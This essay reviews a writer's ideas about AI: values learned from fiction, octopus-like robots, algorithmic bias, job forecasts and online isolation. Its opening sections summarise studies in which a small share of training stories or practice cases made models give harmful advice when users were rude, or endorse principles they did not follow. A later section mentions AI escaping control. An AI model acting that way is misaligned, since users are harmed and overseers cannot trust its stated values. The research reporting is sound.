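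An experiment with classic fiction went less well. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) rewrote out-of-copyright stories to include friendly AIs, such as a steadfast companion for Huckleberry Finn. These stories helped far less than plain documents about AIs making the right choice in dangerous situations, which cut the rate at which a model chose the wrong action from 45 per cent to 9 per cent. Tice and colleagues suggest that too much of fiction is plot and scenery. But the documents also resembled the test questions much more closely than the stories did, and the models were small, so the comparison isn't a fair test of fiction.

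Coleman's favourite characters are nearly all human. *Story Imprinting* (2026) shows that a machine can learn how to behave from human characters, which was unclear until recently. The researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In only 100 of them, the adviser responds to an insult by slipping in something harmful. Afterwards the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. In another set of stories, a character willingly helps with spreadsheets, and only body language hints at how the character feels. After training on these stories, a second model, Kimi-K2.6, chose spreadsheet work over emotional support 66 per cent of the time if the character seemed to enjoy it, and 16 per cent if the character did not.

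A model can pick up something that no character ever says aloud, much as Coleman hopes, but that can include a grudge. The models in *Story Imprinting* took on more habits from characters who resembled them, such as helpful and polite ones. They also took on more from characters with a Yale sweatshirt or a Cambridge mug than from otherwise identical characters from less famous universities (about 50 versus 22 per cent in one test). Coleman wants machines to learn from a diverse range of stories, and quotes the novelist Chimamanda Ngozi Adichie on the danger of knowing only a "single story". This result suggests that diversity may not be enough if a model learns more from some characters than from others.

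What a model learns from texts may not last, either. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, used documents instead of stories. They trained a model on a large body of text about an imaginary trading charter with egalitarian principles, then on 8,192 practice cases in which following the charter was also the most profitable choice. When profit and the charter later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 2 per cent of the practice cases changed to favour profit over the charter, the figure dropped to 13 per cent. In conversation, the second model still endorsed the charter about as readily as the first. A model trained on *Les Misérables* might likewise praise mercy in conversation but rarely act on it.

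### Billye the octopus

In an October 2019 Boston Globe essay, Coleman suggested a very different teacher for machines, the octopus. She describes Billye, a giant Pacific octopus at the Seattle Aquarium, who opened a childproof bottle in under 55 minutes and later did it in five. Coleman argues that engineers have been trying to imitate the human brain, which may be the wrong model. People don't know how they make decisions or store memories, or what consciousness is. She adds that deep learning, which borrows loosely from the brain's networks of neurons, already produces conclusions that its designers can't explain.

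Two-thirds of an octopus's neurons are in its arms, and each arm can grasp and hunt on its own, as London Review of Books' *Other Minds* explains. This is distributed intelligence, in which control is spread over many parts of a body. In her Chautauqua lecture the next year, Coleman said that it might suit robots exploring distant planets, according to The Chautauquan Daily. That's sensible, because a robot leg that slips on loose rock needs to correct itself at once, and it would be wasteful to refer every wobble to a central computer.

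Coleman goes too far when she says that the human brain can't run several tasks at once and independently. People walk while they talk, and the spinal cord pulls a hand off a hot stove before the brain has registered the pain. More importantly, ignorance of the human brain is a poor reason to copy the octopus brain, which scientists understand even less. Octopuses also aren't obviously the cleverest animals to copy. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith, in *The Mind of an Octopus*, says that they do fairly well in laboratory tests but aren't geniuses.

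The blogger Jazz Shaw replied to Coleman on 20 October 2019, in Hot Air's *Should we be modeling AI on octopus brains instead of humans?* Shaw found her ideas interesting but doubted that anyone could reverse-engineer an animal that people can't talk to. He also asked whether octopuses understand compassion. If a machine is going to become conscious one day, he would rather risk one modelled on people, because it might at least feel some compassion for them.

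Shaw's worry has some basis, because most octopuses live alone and have little occasion to look after one another. But he conflates how a mind is organised with what it wants. An engineer can let a robot's arms act independently without making it want what an octopus wants. A human-like brain doesn't guarantee compassion either, since people committed the atrocities that Coleman has helped to document.

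The same distinction makes the two essays easier to reconcile. Engineers could take a robot's control system from the octopus and its values from human stories. But learning values from stories fits poorly with Coleman's remark at Chautauqua that a "human-centric view is limiting at best and dangerous at worst," because the world's literature is itself human-centred. *Moby-Dick* contains a great deal about whales, but most of it is about killing them and using their oil. A machine that learned its values from such books would probably learn to rank animals well below people, a habit Coleman wants both people and machines to give up.

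Coleman concludes from Billye the octopus that all forms of intelligence deserve respect, and the Literary Hub extract ends in much the same way. The view is attractive, but Billye is a slightly misleading example of it. She impresses people because she can open a bottle that they find difficult to open. If that is why she deserves respect, a less intelligent animal deserves less, and Coleman is back to ranking creatures by their intelligence. She would do better to say that an animal's welfare matters because it can suffer, regardless of how intelligent it is.

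AI has progressed since 2019 without closely copying the human or octopus brain. Language models still use artificial neural networks, but unlike a child or an octopus, they learned mainly by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text. Because people wrote that text, and a good deal of it was fiction, Coleman's essay on literature proved a better guide to how companies would build AI than her essay on Billye. Her complaint that designers can't fully explain their systems still holds.

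## Bias, surveillance, work and isolation

Coleman's warnings about bias, surveillance, jobs and isolation mostly concern systems that people already use, so they are easier to check than her hopes for teaching machines values.

### Where bias comes from

Algorithmic bias is systematic unfairness in a system's outputs, and it can come from the data or from the designers' choices. Coleman mostly blames the designers. She told Seattle24x7 that technology "is not born with cognitive bias" but inherits it from the people who code and design it, and that those people are too much alike. She said that 70 per cent of computer science majors at Stanford were male, and quoted the Microsoft researcher Margaret Mitchell, who saw "a sea of dudes" at a technology conference. Coleman wants more varied teams that include people with experience of injustice.

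Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested something close to her claim in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* They had about 400 AI engineers each build a program to predict people's maths scores, and randomly varied the data, incentives and guidance the engineers received. Biased predictions came mostly from biased data. Women and minority engineers didn't write less biased programs than others. But engineers from the same demographic group tended to make the same errors, so averaging predictions across groups gave better results. That is a good argument for varied teams, though it isn't quite Coleman's, because it relies on team members making different mistakes, even if none of them is free of prejudice.

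Designers can also cause bias by choosing the wrong thing to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a program that helped American health systems pick patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's costs, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But less had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program underestimated their needs. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients picked from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Somebody who had struggled to get treatment might well have questioned the assumption, which supports Coleman's call to include people with that kind of experience.

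Her main example is policing. She says police use AI to predict who will commit a crime, and that it often targets innocent people because they know an offender or live in a poor neighbourhood. This can happen even if the programmers aren't prejudiced. Suppose two districts each have 100 drug offences a month, but the police patrol the first twice as heavily. They might make 20 arrests in the first and 10 in the second. A program that learns from arrests will rate the first district twice as dangerous and send more patrols there, which will lead to more arrests.

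Coleman then says that police forces using such predictions, from Chicago to the United Kingdom, are failing to identify people "at all if they have black skin." She conflates predictive lists, which score people from police records without needing an image of a face, with face recognition, which compares photographs. The interviewer brought up face recognition, citing a figure of 117 million Americans in police networks, and said that sentencing software was biased against Black people.

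Coleman is still broadly right about face recognition. In December 2025 Britain's National Physical Laboratory published a test of the software that police use to search a national database of photographs. At one setting, searches for people who weren't in the database produced a false match 0.04 per cent of the time for white people, 4 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people, rising to 9.9 per cent for Black women. Coleman describes software failing to identify anyone, but a false match is more dangerous to an innocent person.

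According to the Guardian, the police briefly used a stricter setting, then went back to the old one after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. A more diverse team of programmers couldn't have prevented that, because the programmers didn't make the decision. If people with experience of injustice are to have a say, they need one in police decisions as well as in programming.

### Weapons, surveillance and hope

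Coleman declined to rank discrimination, autonomous weapons and surveillance when Getting Smart's Tom Vander Ark asked which should worry people. That's understandable, but a government with few inspectors has to choose which to address first. There is a case for starting with weapons, because nobody can reverse a killing, whereas a court can release someone the police wrongly arrested. Coleman's own story about the satellite images, which arrived after everyone was dead, supports this.

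Coleman told the podcast that she had written a lot about autonomous weapons, and "Beyond killer robots" is presumably an example. Her website lists it with three other pieces whose titles suggest an interest in technology and power: "The era of blurred boundaries," "Words: technologies of power" and "Who will design the future?" The list gives only titles, which aren't enough to establish her priorities.

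When governments had just begun to consider phone apps to trace infected people's contacts, Coleman thought the apps could save lives. But she feared that leaders would use the panic to seize power and that a few companies or autocrats would control the data. In her view, the same tools would do good "in the right hands" but lead to deaths if the wrong people controlled them.

This relies too much on finding the right people to hold the data. Singapore's government told people that it would use data from its tracing app only for tracing. In January 2021 the same government, which had held the data throughout, admitted that the police could also obtain it for criminal investigations. Apple and Google had designed a safer system that kept the record of contacts on each person's phone, so officials had no central store to use for other purposes. Keeping the data on phones is one way to build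 a value into technology, and it is much simpler than teaching a machine compassion.

Coleman also told Vander Ark that it is "a rebellion to be optimistic" in devastating times, and that people need to be. She said her work on war crimes had shown her the worst of humanity, but also the courage of people who survived it. This is a good reason to keep working when the odds look poor, but it isn't evidence that the odds are good. People can campaign hard against autonomous weapons even if they expect to lose.

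### The job forecasts

Coleman told Seattle24x7 that people are "woefully unprepared for the coming automation tsunami." She said that automation would at first affect perhaps as much as 47 per cent of the activities within jobs, and that two Oxford researchers thought 45 per cent of US employment was at risk. She seems to have swapped the figures. The Oxford estimate is 47 per cent, while the consulting firm McKinsey estimated in 2015 that existing technology could automate 45 per cent of the activities people are paid to do. The difference of two percentage points hardly matters, but losing some of the activities in a job is very different from losing the whole job.

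The Oxford researchers are Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who wrote *The Future of Employment* (2013). They decided by hand whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations, then trained a program on those decisions and used it to score all 702 occupations in their data. The program used nine features of the work, such as manual dexterity, originality and persuasion. Frey and Osborne classed jobs that scored above 0.7 out of 1 as high risk, and these made up 47 per cent of employment. The program reproduced their decisions well, which shows that the decisions were consistent but not that they were right.

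Frey and Osborne called these jobs "potentially automatable," perhaps within a decade or two, and did not try to forecast which jobs people would actually have. By December 2026, more than a decade later, there had been no tsunami of job losses. US unemployment in November was 4.0 per cent, although hiring had stalled and payrolls had fallen by 6,000, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) gives Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI since May 2023, in a country with roughly 160 million payroll jobs. The count leaves out people whom companies never hired because of AI, and some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

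Automation has also come in a surprising order. Frey and Osborne expected computers to replace drivers, clerks and factory workers first. They thought scientists and engineers were among the safest, and used mathematicians to illustrate why. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI in November 2026 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859. The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

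Coleman's dates for when AI will manage particular tasks come from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers. Each date is the year by which the researchers, taken together, gave AI a 50 per cent chance of managing the task. Coleman leaves out that probability, so the dates sound more certain than they are.

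| Task | Coleman's date | Survey's date | What AI would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 2024 | 2024 | Translate about as well as a fluent speaker with no training as a translator |
| School essay | 2027 | 2026 | Write a history essay that earns high grades and passes plagiarism detectors |
| Retail work | 2031 | 2031 | Do a salesperson's job better and more cheaply |
| Bestseller | 2049 | 2049 | Write a novel or story good enough for the New York Times list |
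| Surgery | 2053 | 2053 | Do a surgeon's job better and more cheaply |

Coleman gives the survey's date for driving a truck as the date for writing essays. AI reached the translation standard roughly on time, and ChatGPT was writing passable school essays within weeks of its release in November 2022, well ahead of the forecast. The other forecast dates have not yet arrived.

The researchers' forecasts for mathematics were much less accurate. In 2016 they estimated that AI able to routinely prove publishable new theorems was about 43 years away. In 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers when AI would solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They estimated 27 years, and Alpöge's proof came after three. By contrast, the 2016 group expected a robot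 to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022, but the 2023 group still put this in the future.

There was already another reason to be careful with the dates when Coleman quoted them. The researchers surveyed in 2016 gave AI an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, but said 122 years when asked about every occupation. The two questions are nearly the same, so much of the difference probably came from the wording.

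Coleman told her Chautauqua audience that experts are often the worst forecasters, and these surveys give her some support. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that superforecasters, generalists who have excellent records of prediction but know less about AI than the experts, also underestimated AI's progress on three standard tests.

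Even an accurate forecast of when AI will be able to do a job is a poor guide to when people will lose that job. The 2016 researchers expected AI to match telephone banking staff by about 2024. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. That is a slow decline for work that might seem ideally suited to chatbots. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

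### Who gets the free time

Coleman hopes that automation will give people more time for "dreaming, inventing and exploring." Outspoken Agency describes one of her talks as promising more time for creative pursuits and whole new occupations. In the Seattle24x7 interview, she says this depends on society sharing wealth and resources more fairly, but she gives that condition only half a sentence.

If software took over half the work in an office of ten clerks who each work 40 hours a week, the owner could give everyone a 20-hour week on full pay, or dismiss five clerks and keep the savings. The future Coleman describes depends on owners choosing the first option, but a competitive business will usually prefer the second, which would give the dismissed clerks more free time but leave them without an income.

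She mentioned to Vander Ark "the proper use" of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost over $3 trillion a year, more than two-fifths of what the federal government spends. Very productive machines might make that affordable, but Congress would still have to tax their owners, and Coleman says the political system is deadlocked. An American payment also wouldn't reach a call centre worker in another country who lost a job to American software. This is a serious gap for a human rights lawyer, since everyone is supposed to have the same rights.

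### The Age of Atomization

By May 2023, when Coleman published "The Age of Atomization," much of this hope had gone. Atomization is her term for the way personalised digital technology separates people. She argues that even with earlier inventions, people still had to meet at work, at school and in public, where they had to be kind to their neighbours and find some agreement. Now they can order coffee, borrow library books, find a partner and get divorced through a screen.

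Companies choose what each person sees online. They earn money from advertising, so they want people to keep scrolling, and quarrels and extreme posts hold attention better than nuance does. People end up in what Coleman calls "digital cubicles," often among others like themselves, and believe they chose what the feed selected for them. She expects generative AI to make this worse, because anyone can use it to produce convincing falsehoods. She doesn't mention people confiding in chatbots instead of friends, which now seems to isolate people just as directly.

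The essay combines several harms that needn't occur together. A man who watches cookery videos alone every night is isolated but may not hate anyone, while his sister may have a busy social life among friends who all despise the other political party. We therefore can't infer much about hatred from evidence of isolation, or vice versa.

Coleman's evidence of harm is a report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). She says it shows teenage girls in serious distress, and she holds social media directly responsible for part of it. The report, evidently the CDC's *Youth Risk Behavior Survey Data Summary & Trends Report* (2023), draws on a survey of high-school students conducted every two years. The share of girls who had felt persistently sad or hopeless rose from 36 per cent in 2011 to 57 per cent in 2021. That rise is alarming, but the survey doesn't show its cause,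 because different students answer each time and the CDC only began asking how often they used social media in 2023. The pandemic can't explain the whole rise, because the figure had already reached 47 per cent in 2019.

There is better evidence that feeds make people hostile. For their 2025 paper *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US election campaign. For ten days, a browser extension moved posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or to democracy up or down their feeds. Those who saw fewer such posts felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt about two points colder. The change is small, although the researchers compare it to about three years of ordinary change in how Americans feel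 about the other party.

Turning off personalised ranking may not achieve as much. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. Over three months in 2020, these users spent less time on the platforms but became no less polarised. What a feed promotes seems to matter, as well as whether an algorithm arranges it.

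*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial relevant to loneliness, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned participants to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The people who used it most were lonelier at the end and socialised less with other people. But participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the reverse. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. The result is consistent with Coleman's fear of isolation but doesn't show that chatbots cause it.

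### Divided people and misaligned machines

Coleman writes in the essay that people should worry less about AI's "alignment risk" than about what a divided society will do with its tools. Her emphasis has changed since 2019, when she called teaching machines values a moral imperative, but she had already told Seattle24x7, "It's not technology we have to fear, it's people." That remark was about the people who build machines, and her 2023 argument extends it to everyone who uses them.

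A social media feed shows how closely the two risks are connected. Its reward signal is something like clicks or time spent, so if it learns that anger keeps people scrolling, it will show them posts that make them angry, regardless of what they would have preferred. This is a small failure of alignment for the users, but it may be a success for the owners, who wanted advertising revenue and got it. Coleman could fairly reply that better alignment helps little if the machine is aligned with the wrong people.

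But that doesn't make misalignment the lesser danger. A machine that escapes its owners' control could harm even a united society, and a divided one would probably find it harder to agree on precautions. In a 2023 survey of researchers by Grace and colleagues, between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to advanced AI causing an outcome as bad as human extinction. More than half also thought that false information, authoritarian control and worsening inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern. Work on the two kinds of risk competes for money and attention, but work on one is rarely a reason to neglect the other.

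### Digital third places

Coleman's remedy is to build "digital third places," online meeting spaces modelled on parks, libraries and town halls. A third place is somewhere other than home or work where people spend time together. People and algorithms would still organise these spaces, but not for profit, and visitors would count as "more than just our data." Her example is New Public, a project that encourages technologists to design healthier public spaces online.

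The experiment on X gives this idea some support because it shows that a feed with different priorities can make people slightly less hostile. Removing the advertisements wouldn't be enough, though. An ad-free forum run by volunteers can also be spiteful, and people may still prefer the commercial feed because it is more entertaining.

Someone also has to pay for the servers and the moderators. Taxes pay for most public libraries, but an American city that ran its own forum would have trouble removing hateful posts, since the First Amendment severely limits a government's power to choose between lawful opinions. A charity that ran the forum could remove them, if it found enough donors. Coleman complains that people "substituted smartphones for parks," and people would still use a kinder website on their phones. Such a site could greatly help people who are housebound or live far from a town.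 For most other people, the money might do more good keeping the local library open in the evenings.
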